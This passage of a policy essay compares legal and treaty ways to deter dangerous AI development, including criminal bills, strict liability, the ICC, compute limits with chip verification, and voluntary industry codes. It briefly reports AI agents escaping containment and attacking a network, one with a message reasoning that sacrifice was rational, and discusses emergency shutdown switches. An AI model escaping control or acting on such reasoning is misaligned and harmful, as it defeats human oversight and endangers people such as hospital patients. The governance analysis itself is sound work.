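These arguments do not apply to narrow safety duties. Slabe accepts strict liability for a lab that misses a reporting deadline or releases a model without a required audit. A law could also impose strict liability for skipping a containment test. A careful company can comply with such a rule, so it would not be punished for bad luck, and prosecutors would only have to prove that the test did not take place. Judges would probably insist on a modest penalty, but such fines can still deter if inspectors find most violations and the fines exceed what companies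 save by skipping the test.

### Punishing the AI itself

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the law professors Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch considered the more radical option of punishing an AI system itself. They focused on cases where a system causes harm that would be criminal if a person had caused it, but nobody behind the system is guilty of a crime. They argued that punishing the system could be coherent in theory, since the law already punishes companies, which have no minds of their own. A conviction could publicly condemn the harm and deter developers, who would lose a valuable product if a court ordered the system destroyed.

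They nevertheless rejected the idea, because it could have significant drawbacks and would require radical changes to the law. They preferred modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, possibly with wider civil liability.

Their conclusion still seems right. If the purpose is to make developers lose money, a court can fine them or order them to withdraw the model without prosecuting the software. The threat of punishment would deter the system only if it cared about being punished and took the threat into account. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, one message that investigators recovered from the agents in the Hugging Face attack read "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." One message does not establish that an agent has stable preferences, but an agent that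 acted on such reasoning would be hard to deter.

### How the designs compare

The table applies each design to the hospital case. It separates strict liability for the harm from strict liability for the missing test.

| Design | Fault to prove | Defence | Who is charged | Penalty | When the crime is complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Recklessness, for individuals | None reported beyond denying recklessness | Decision-makers, other individuals and companies | Up to 20 years; dissolution and forfeiture | When the lab builds an agent with a forbidden trait |
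| Failure to prevent harm | None | Reasonable precautions and due diligence | The company | Left to legislators | When the harm passes the threshold |
| AI as employee | Whatever the existing crime requires, inferred from a pattern | As for the existing crime; good safeguards do not excuse | The company | As for the existing crime | When the agent enters the network |
| Florida's plan | Left to legislators | Left to legislators | The company | Left to legislators | Not at all, unless the agent helped a human criminal |
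| Strict liability for harm | None | None | The company | Probably a modest fine | When the network fails |
| Strict liability for the missing test | None | None | The company or a manager | Probably a modest fine | When the agent runs without the test |
| Punishing the AI | The system's own, or none | Unclear | The AI system | Destruction or modification | When the agent enters the network |

Only the Sanders–Casar bill and a strict safety duty would let prosecutors act before the agent left the lab. The safety duty would burden developers much less, because they could comply by running the test, while the bill would make them give up the agent.

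### Vague definitions

Schlangen objects in Reason that the bill bans systems for what they could do and leaves important terms vague. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it mentions recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, only once, without defining it. A company could also argue for years about whether a tool "greatly" accelerates research.

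To show how soon the bill would matter, Schlangen cites METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The bill's sponsors say that existing models can hack into computers and automate AI research, so Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that frontier labs already have. Tom's Guide observes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. That may also be true, because a weaker chatbot might have none of the listed traits.

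Supporters could reply that a ban has to apply before superintelligence exists, because enforcement might be impossible afterward. That justifies banning some precursors, but the law still has to define them clearly. US courts can strike down a criminal law if people cannot tell what it forbids, and a possible 20-year prison sentence gives them good reason to examine the wording closely. Requiring recklessness helps somewhat, because it protects people who had no idea that the ban might cover their system. Regulators could help more by publishing tests for each trait, with a score above which a system is illegal.

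The limit of 10²⁵ operations is far clearer, and a company can calculate in advance whether a model will exceed it. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A small model trained for hacking could disable a hospital, making it more dangerous than a much larger model that only translates documents.

Slabe's "reasonable precautions" are vague too. Negligence law has long used this kind of standard, but courts can usually compare the defendant's conduct with an industry's settled practice. AI developers have few settled practices for containing agents, so juries might treat the harm itself as proof that the precautions were inadequate. Official guidance on what counts as reasonable would reduce this risk, as long as someone kept it up to date.

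### Concealment of near misses

A company that finds an escaped agent must decide whether to report it. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, reporting the escape could amount to confessing that the system had a forbidden trait. Under Diamantis's approach, each report would add to the pattern from which a court could infer guilt. Slabe's offence might lead a company to keep better records of its precautions, but records of earlier escapes would also help prosecutors argue that those precautions were inadequate.

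In 2018 a London jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 employees, of failing to prevent bribery under a similar British law. The firm had reported the bribes itself, and the jury rejected its argument that its procedures were adequate for a business of its size. The judge imposed no fine because the firm was dormant and had no assets, but other companies could still conclude that reporting is risky.

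Aviation offers one solution. US regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a system run by NASA, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. An AI law could similarly protect companies that promptly reported escapes and punish those that hid them. Admati and colleagues' model gives reason for caution, since a company that expects leniency may take more risks. Protecting only reports made before an incident caused serious harm would limit that problem, because the company would still face full punishment for a disaster.

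Even with a promise of leniency, developers would still be tempted to conceal an offence if it was serious enough. The promise means less to executives facing 20 years in prison than to pilots who might lose their licences for a few months. Severe penalties therefore work better against deliberate concealment than against the escapes that a regulator wants developers to report.

### Rare convictions

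Slabe concedes that the kind of offence he proposes rarely produces convictions. He says the purpose is to change how the industry behaves, and a trial would at least examine a company's safeguards in public. Even if nobody stood trial, companies might improve their procedures on their lawyers' advice.

Yet companies can also adopt procedures just for show. In Shirley's study of US settlements, agreements that required compliance programmes had no clearly better results than those without the requirement. If Nagin is right that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, a new offence will do little to deter a company that expects never to be prosecuted, however well the offence is drafted. Slabe's design would make conviction more likely once a case reaches court, but it would do less to make prosecutors more likely to discover a case or choose to bring it.

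Forced dissolution is probably the least credible of the proposed penalties. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice over its work for Enron. The firm collapsed, and thousands of employees lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm. Prosecutors became warier of charging large companies, and would probably hesitate even more to charge an AI developer if hospitals and government departments used its models every day. A developer that expected such hesitation could discount the threat.

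A minor offence with regular inspections avoids much of this. Prosecutors are more likely to seek a fine for a missing test than to close a company, and they would have far more opportunities to seek such fines.

### Lost benefits and development abroad

The pause would have the largest downside. While it lasted, companies could not train better models for medicine or engineering, and the ban on modification might stop them from fixing a dangerous fault in a model in use. The bill gives the new department a role in removing dangerous capabilities, so an exception for safety repairs would fit its purpose. Nobody knows how long the pause would last, because a president who disliked it could shorten it by staffing the department quickly and approving weak rules, while one who liked it could prolong it by delaying those steps.

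Whether that delay is justified depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, told the Associated Press that an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of current development. Anyone who agrees should accept a long delay to reduce the risk even modestly. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million would probably prefer Slabe's offence or a testing requirement, because either would let most of the benefits continue.

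A US ban could also push research to other countries. The bill tries to prevent this by directing the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. Its ban on funding forbidden systems might also apply to Americans who invest in a foreign lab. Foreign developers might follow US rules to keep American customers. These measures would have less effect on a lab that built systems only for itself or its government.

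Similar laws elsewhere would help, but none seems close. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills like this one very rarely become law. A narrow duty to test agents would give companies less reason to move abroad than a ban would, since testing would be much less of a burden than leaving their staff, investors and data centres behind. Neither law would let American prosecutors punish a foreign government that built a dangerous system for its own army.

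## Governments: the Biological Weapons Convention and the International Criminal Court

A government that builds a dangerous AI system for its army has little to fear from ordinary prosecutors, because it controls its police, and foreign courts can rarely reach its officials. International law offers two other ways to deter it. Countries can ban a technology by treaty, and since 2002 the International Criminal Court (ICC) has been able to try individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes.

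### Why a state cannot go to prison

A state that breaks an international obligation must stop the breach and repair the harm, so its responsibility resembles civil liability. In 2007 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, ruled that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 men and boys. The court awarded Bosnia no money. A separate United Nations tribunal sent individuals to prison, including the Bosnian Serb general Ratko Mladić. Even a large payment would have fallen mainly on Serbian taxpayers, much as a corporate fine falls on shareholders.

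Prosecuting officials is difficult too. Serving presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers have immunity from the criminal courts of other countries. In 2023 French judges issued an arrest warrant for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, over chemical attacks on civilians. France's highest court cancelled it in July 2025 because he had been in office when the judges issued it. He had since lost power, so judges could issue a new warrant, but he had fled to Russia, and only Russia could arrest him there.

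The ICC does not recognise these immunities, but it has no police (Jo and Simmons, 2016, *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*). The court issued a warrant for Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in 2023. Mongolia, a member of the court, did not arrest him when he visited the next year. The Philippines did hand over its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, in 2025, but his political rivals were in power by then.

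The International Criminal Court can generally try only crimes committed in a member country or by a member country's citizens. The United States, China and Russia have not joined. The UN Security Council can refer other cases to the court, but any of these three countries can veto a referral.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), Britain's draft also banned research and provided for inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

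Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their own programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the treaty. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if war seemed likely. *Biological Weapons*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists, puts the workforce at 25,000 to 32,000, though some estimates are higher. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian agency, did much of the work. Alibek, who was one of its senior managers for years, describes in his memoir *Biohazard* a network that included nearly every important government institution.

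In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no inspector had the right to check. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, later admitted that an accident at a military laboratory had caused the outbreak.

Western governments did not learn how large the programme was until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed the Soviet leadership as many as 15 times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it.

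Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and promised to dismiss the officers who had run the programme. Leitenberg reports that they kept their jobs, and apparently none of them ever stood trial. Russia also agreed in 1992 to give outsiders access to its military laboratories, but talks on how to do so collapsed in 1996. Zilinskas (2016) reports in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* that Russian officials under Putin went back to claiming the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

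In Becker's terms, the chance of being caught and the severity of the punishment were both close to zero. The programme stayed largely hidden for 17 years after the treaty, and its managers lost nothing when it came to light. The ban didn't stop a superpower that wanted biological weapons, though it may still have discouraged governments that wanted them less or feared scandal more.

### Chemical weapons and inspection

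The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has much stronger provisions. Members must declare their chemical weapons and the plants that make them, and destroy both while international inspectors watch. The inspectors also visit commercial chemical factories. A member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country.

Eight countries together declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Inspectors confirmed that all of it was destroyed, and the United States finished last, in July 2023. No comparable record exists for biological weapons, because nobody outside Russia has been able to confirm what happened in its military laboratories.

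The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires each member to make violations a crime under its own law. The Biological Weapons Convention requires members to prohibit and prevent violations but doesn't mention criminal penalties. Domestic criminal law can deter terrorists and companies, but a government is unlikely to enforce it against its own secret programme. In one of the best-known American prosecutions under the chemical weapons law, Carol Anne Bond was convicted for spreading chemicals on the door handle and mailbox of her husband's lover. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2014, ruling that Congress had not meant the law to cover such a minor assault.

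Governments have broken the Chemical Weapons Convention despite its inspections. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but evidently kept some capacity. International investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had carried out several more attacks, including one in Douma in 2018 that killed 43 people. The other members suspended Syria's vote in the treaty organisation, a very light penalty for such attacks.

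Russia declared its chemical weapons stocks destroyed in 2017. The following year, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy with Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet chemists developed in secret. A local woman later died from exposure to it. Britain charged three men it identified as Russian military intelligence officers, but Russia denies involvement and doesn't extradite its citizens. It did, however, jail Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who helped reveal the Novichok programme in 1992, before prosecutors dropped the case against him.

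Inspection has therefore worked well for large stocks that governments declared and agreed to destroy, but less well for small amounts that a government was determined to hide. This is a serious weakness because a few kilograms of nerve agent can kill many people. For AI, inspection would similarly depend on whether a dangerous project needs enough equipment for inspectors to find it.

### Does the International Criminal Court save lives?

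Jo and Simmons tested whether the ICC deters killings even though it has no police. They studied 101 countries that had experienced a civil war since 1945, and 264 rebel groups, from 1989 to 2011. They used data from media reports to count the civilians whom government forces or rebels intentionally killed each year. They compared governments that had joined the court with those that had not, allowing for differences such as whether a civil war was under way and how democratic the country was.

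*Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* estimated that a government that would otherwise kill 100 civilians would kill about 53 if it joined the court. The results for rebels contained an error because the data included some observations twice. Jo and Simmons (2017) published a correction with new estimates for rebels and confirmed that the results for governments still stood.

The table shows how many killings the estimates imply for every 100 that would otherwise occur. The rebel figures are the corrected coefficients converted into the same form.

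| Change | Killings by governments | Killings by rebels |
|---|---|---|
| The government joins the court | 53 | 171 |
| The prosecutor takes one more step a year, such as opening an investigation | 57 | 89 (weakly significant) |
| The country strengthens its own law on these crimes by one step on a four-point scale | 61 | 93 (not significant) |

Membership may not have caused rebels to kill more people. Some governments join because they want the court to prosecute rebels, and they are more likely to want this if the rebels are especially brutal. The encouraging result has the same problem, because a government that joins may already have decided to treat civilians better. Jo and Simmons matched similar countries and controlled for earlier human rights trials and peace efforts, and the effect remained. However, these methods cannot rule out an earlier decision that the data did not capture.

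The estimates also depend on a small share of the observations. Government forces killed civilians in 27% of the civil-war years and 3% of the other years, so about nine-tenths of the country-years had no recorded government killings. An earlier version of the study put the average reduction at 60%. An openDemocracy article called that version's methods shaky and argued that any effect was far smaller.

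A reduction of nearly half is surprising for a court that had indicted only about 35 people when the study appeared. Fear of prison alone is an unlikely explanation, because killers would have to respond strongly to a very small risk, the opposite of what Nagin found for ordinary crime. Jo and Simmons offer a more plausible explanation, which they call social deterrence. A government that kills civilians after joining the court risks losing foreign aid and support at home, even if nobody is arrested.

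Their evidence fits this explanation. Governments that had joined the court cut their killings more if they received more aid, while aid made little difference among those that hadn't joined. An additional human rights organisation was associated with three to six fewer killings in member countries and almost no change in the others. The leaders who responded were those who needed something from people who cared about the court. Some individuals also seem to have feared prosecution itself. Vicente Castaño, a Colombian paramilitary leader, reportedly disarmed partly for that reason. The court had little effect in Sudan and Libya, where it issued indictments.

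The threat of prosecution can also prolong wars, because a leader who expects to go to The Hague after a peace deal has a reason to keep fighting. Prorok (2017), in *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice?*, found that civil wars were less likely to end when the court was actively involved and leaders faced little risk of punishment at home. The court could be too weak to deter a leader's crimes yet frightening enough to prolong his war, though Jo and Simmons think critics who claim both contradict themselves. Prosecution may seem remote to him before he orders a massacre but likely once the court has issued a warrant for his arrest.

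These findings are not reassuring about AI because the United States and China, the leaders in the technology, do not depend on foreign aid and have not joined the court. Their leaders could still care about their reputation or trade, but the study offers no evidence that an international court would deter them.

### A crime of endangering humanity

The ICC's existing crimes would also fit a reckless AI project poorly, because prosecutors generally have to prove intent and an attack on particular victims. *Endangering Humanity* (McKinnon, 2017) proposes a new international crime called postericide, which would cover intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity".

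The forbidden conduct is creating or worsening what McKinnon calls an extinction mechanism, a process that could wipe out humanity if it continued. In one of her examples, a corporation cools the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere and then collapses, so temperatures shoot up. She names AI among the technologies that might go catastrophically wrong. Companies or states would usually run such projects, but the court would try the individuals responsible.

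McKinnon compares postericide to drunk driving. It would be a conduct offence, so prosecutors would not have to wait for a catastrophe. It would also be new to international criminal law, which she says has no crimes of endangerment and always requires intention.

She bases the proposal on the security of living and future people. People cannot enjoy their other rights if their physical safety and access to food could vanish, and a process leading towards extinction would threaten both everywhere. This argument does not depend on whether the end of humanity would be bad in itself, which philosophers dispute.

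The comparison with drunk driving is hard to apply to AI in practice. Legislators can set a blood alcohol limit because they know roughly how often drivers crash at each level, but nobody has comparable figures for AI systems. McKinnon suggests that people should disregard precise probabilities only when they understand how the harm would occur and can see the conditions for it building up. She puts AI in a group of dangers for which there is much less evidence or reliable theory. A defendant could use that concession to argue that the danger was too speculative to count.

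The need to prove recklessness is a further obstacle, because an official who sincerely thought a system was safe would not be guilty, even if most experts disagreed. A negligence standard would cover more of these officials, but governments would be even less willing to accept it for such a serious crime.

McKinnon also acknowledges that the new crime might weaken an already fragile system of international law and, like some of the domestic proposals, lead powerful people to hide dangerous work. She leaves open what the punishment should be and how to attribute a group's conduct to individuals.

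Even if enough countries agreed to add the new crime, the court's rules would let members reject it for their own citizens and territory. The governments with the most advanced AI could stay out.

*International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a narrower crime, omnicide, which covers only the intentional destruction of humanity and would have its own treaty. Governments would probably accept this more easily, but it would not cover a government that caused a catastrophe while racing to build a powerful system. It would be most useful against terrorists and cults who want to kill everyone, but they are unlikely to fear prison.

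### International limits on AI training

Some writers would rather stop governments and companies from building dangerous systems in the first place. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, propose a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train an AI system. They would set it at 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. Developers working below this limit but above a lower danger threshold would have to show that their systems were safe. Only a single international institution could train anything larger. It would also maintain an emergency switch for halting training or withdrawing a deployed system, and test it in regular drills.

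Computing power is a natural target for monitoring because training a leading model takes many specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Governments could record each chip when it leaves the factory and track its sale. Satellite images and electricity use could reveal large data centres, and inspectors could visit them to count the chips.

But finding a data centre does not show what it is used for, because a company could use the same chips to train a forbidden model or to answer millions of customers' questions. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to tell the difference. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were working on. The owner would give inspectors a record of the training, and the inspectors would rerun small parts of it to check that the fingerprints matched. If a large share of the computing time had no honest explanation,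 the inspectors would know that something was wrong.

How well this works depends on where governments set the limit. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful training operations a second, or about 10²¹ in a month. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore need about 100,000 chips for a month and draw more than 100 megawatts, as much as a small city, which would be difficult to hide. A run of 10²⁴ operations would need only about 1,000 chips, which would fit inside an ordinary data centre. Miotti and Wasil's limit would rule out more of the dangerous systems than a higher limit would, but inspectors would find it much harder to enforce.

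The Soviet Union used Biopreparat to hide biological weapons work behind civilian research. A government could hide AI work in a similar way, so inspectors would need access to military sites as well as commercial ones, and governments would worry about exposing their secrets. Shavit's method may reduce this worry, since inspectors could check how an owner had used its chips without taking a copy of the model. But it needs secure hardware that nobody has tested against a determined government.

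### Rivalry and the US-China talks

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, after President Trump met Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, with another exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could stop an accident from being mistaken for an attack. But the dialogue is still far from an agreement to limit superintelligence, which Trump wants to encourage.

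Many people think that rivalry makes a real limit impossible. Two rival governments might both prefer that neither build a superintelligence than that both race to build one. But if one stopped and the other continued in secret, the one that continued could gain a decisive military advantage. A government therefore wants to build the system first if it expects its rival to cheat, and may be tempted to cheat even if it expects its rival to comply. Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme soon after the United States gave up its own.

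Verification counters this argument by reducing the benefit of cheating. Suppose, for illustration, that a secret project needs 18 months to produce a decisive system and inspectors would probably find it within six. The other side would then have a year to restart its own work or respond in some other way. A government would gain little by cheating, and neither side would have to trust the other or expect a court to punish violations. If detection took 17 years, as it did with Soviet biological weapons, the argument for racing would still hold.

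The Soviet Union did accept serious inspections of its missiles. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's governments destroy nearly 2,700 missiles in total, while the secret Soviet biological programme continued. This suggests that inspection made a difference, though missiles are easier to count than bacteria and Soviet leaders may have accepted inspectors only where they already meant to comply. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of building a forbidden missile and left the treaty in 2019.

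Such a treaty would be harder to maintain for AI than it was for missiles, because training methods keep improving. As researchers learn to build equally capable systems with fewer chips, governments would have to lower the limit and inspectors would have to look for smaller projects. Eventually a dangerous training run might be small enough to hide. The two countries therefore have a better chance of verifying a limit if they agree on it while the most dangerous systems still require enormous data centres.

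## Voluntary codes outside AI: chemical plants and gene-edited babies

Companies and scientists also set limits on themselves, usually without a treaty or a court to enforce them. Most of these codes are hard to evaluate because nobody outside measures the conduct they cover. Two are easier to evaluate because some of the conduct is public. US chemical companies adopted a safety and pollution code in 1989, and the government publishes each plant's toxic releases. An international summit of scientists declared in 2015 that creating gene-edited babies would be irresponsible at that stage, and the first person known to have created them announced it himself.

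### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls also showed that people who lived far from a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so one company's accident could hurt careful companies too. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have policed their members' environmental practices only in industries that the public distrusts.

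The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes covering pollution, process safety, workers' health, emergency planning, distribution and the later use of their products. The codes contained more than 100 management practices but no targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without stating how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

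Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. Antitrust law also restricts how competitors can penalize one another. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied mainly on embarrassment, since executives met regularly and could see whose company was falling behind.

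### Members' emissions

Since 1987, US manufacturers above a certain size have had to report the toxic chemicals that each plant releases. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, until 1996. Only 130 to 160 firms took part in Responsible Care, but they owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They adjusted for plant size by estimating how much a plant of a given size would normally release in each branch of the industry and each year. They then scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that norm, averaged the scores for each firm, and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

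Members improved more slowly than nonmembers. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that test is weak because it relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Neither test showed any sign that the code helped. Members still became cleaner, since the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

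Companies choose whether to join, which complicates any comparison of members with non-members. The code may look worse than it is if companies join because they are struggling to reduce pollution and want help, or better than it is if companies that already plan to clean up join for the publicity. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for factors that would influence a company's decision to join but would not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, they noted in an earlier working paper that political pressure over a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might give the whole company a reason to join, but would not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

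They estimated from data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Plants in the sample cut their pollution by about 4% a year, so this increase offset more than three years of reductions. The method assumes that companies do not carry cleaner technology from one plant to another, which is questionable because the code was supposed to spread such knowledge. It is also unclear why a pollution code would increase pollution. Both studies support the finding that members did no better than other companies, so that finding is more reliable than the estimate of harm.

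### Joining for cover

King and Lenox suspected adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the participants its founders least want. Outsiders who cannot tell how careful each chemical company is may take membership as a sign of care. Dirty companies gain much more from this than clean ones, which have little to hide. After an accident, a dirty company can tell a court or a newspaper that it followed accepted practice. If the association admits dirty companies and cannot make them improve, membership stops being a useful sign, and clean companies have less reason to belong.

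The evidence that dirty companies joined to hide behind the code is mixed. In 1990 members released more pollution than non-members of similar size in the same branch of the industry, and tended to work in dirtier branches. But the association dates from 1872 and imposed the code on its existing members, so many had joined before the code existed. Firms that joined later resembled existing members, and King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies to join. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully than non-members.

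Another explanation is moral hazard, where companies make less effort once membership protects them. This would explain slow improvement even if the original members had no bad motives. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one company's accident harmed other chemical companies more after a major industry crisis than before it, and that this effect weakened once Responsible Care existed. The code therefore seems to have protected reputations even though members' emissions improved no faster than anyone else's. Companies have less reason to police a careless competitor if its accidents no longer hurt them, which weakens peer pressure.

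### Accidents

The most favourable evidence concerns accidents, which are closer to catastrophic harm than routine pollution is. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. It estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%.

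This estimate is shaky. Members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12, so the apparent benefit depends on how the model corrects for members' plants being more dangerous. In their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report that the effect was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply, and that they found no significant effect on fatal accidents. They also estimated that, per 100 plants, membership prevented 5.75 accidents of the kinds most relevant to the code. Those accidents are a subset of the total, so this figure and the overall estimate can both be right only if membership caused nearly three extra accidents of other kinds.

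A simpler comparison of members with similar non-members gave an estimated benefit of 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants. Given the members' actual accident rate, that implies a reduction of roughly 30%, which is more believable and would still be substantial for a code without penalties.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a good explanation for why the code might reduce accidents but not pollution. Accidents are expensive for the company, and managers can prevent some of them by paying more attention to safety. Workers cooperate because they can get hurt. Cutting pollution often requires costly new equipment, and companies gain little from reducing releases that the law allows. Chief executives who had to sign a safety report and face their peers every quarter may simply have paid more attention to a problem they already had reason to fix.

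### Outside auditors

King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the chemical industry first resisted his research with Lenox, then responded constructively. In 2002 the American Chemistry Council announced that outside auditors would certify its members. Some members objected that audits would be expensive during a downturn and would replace ethics with paperwork, according to Quality Digest. Certification became mandatory in 2005.

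Critics of voluntary codes often ask for third-party certification, but it had little measurable effect here. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after certification was introduced and found no statistically significant effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. However, serious accidents are rare, so even a sample of 1,136 facilities could miss a moderate improvement.

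The most likely reason for the disappointing results is that the auditors certify a management system. They check that a company sets goals, assigns responsibility and reviews its progress, but they do not limit what it may release. Schell-Busey and colleagues found that inspections reduce corporate offending, but government inspectors, unlike these auditors, can usually enforce legal limits. King is more optimistic, and cites evidence that members became more likely to have environmental management systems that reduce toxic waste. He credits his own research with helping to bring about the reform, so he is not a disinterested judge of it.

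Companies that fail to complete their audits now go through the American Chemistry Council's governance process, according to its *Responsible Care RCMS Illustrating Progress and Performance Third Party Audits*. The council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* reports more than 2,000 audits since 2004 and a 24% fall since 2017 in the most serious class of process safety events. In a July 2026 press release, the council also claimed that members were three times safer than the chemical business as a whole. These figures are encouraging, but they do not show how much the code contributed, because members may do different work from other companies and plants outside the programme may have improved too.

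### A rule against gene-edited babies

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so a child born from it can pass the change on to later generations. CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made this much easier after 2012. In December 2015 the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to start a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. They also wanted regulators to oversee any such use. They encouraged laboratory research and did not ask for a permanent ban.

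China already had stricter rules. In 2003 its health ministry forbade fertility clinics to manipulate the genes of embryos for reproduction, and ethical guidelines issued the same year forbade scientists to implant embryos used in research. Neither set of rules made violations punishable by prison.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene HIV normally needs to infect cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent fathers from passing on the virus by washing their sperm. The twins therefore faced the unknown risks of editing for very little medical benefit.

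He Jiankui knew about the ethical debate. That same month, a journal published five ethical principles for gene editing that he had drafted with colleagues, though it retracted the article a few months later. He could persuade himself that he had met the summit's conditions, because nobody had defined how safe was safe enough or how to recognise a consensus. In 2017 a committee of the US national academies had said that trials might be acceptable in future under strict conditions, and he reportedly took this as encouragement.

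Peer pressure also failed to stop He Jiankui. Several American scientists knew something about his plans, and some advised him against them. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate and an adviser to one of He's companies, learned of a pregnancy in April 2018. Mello objected by email but did not make it public. The summit had not given scientists anywhere to report a breach, and many would hesitate to expose a colleague over work they knew about only from private conversations.

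### The sentence and the new law

The university dismissed He Jiankui in January 2019. That December a court in Shenzhen convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally. It found that they had deliberately broken national rules and forged ethical review documents in pursuit of fame and profit. It also found that a third gene-edited child had been born. The court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. One colleague received a two-year prison sentence and the other a suspended sentence.

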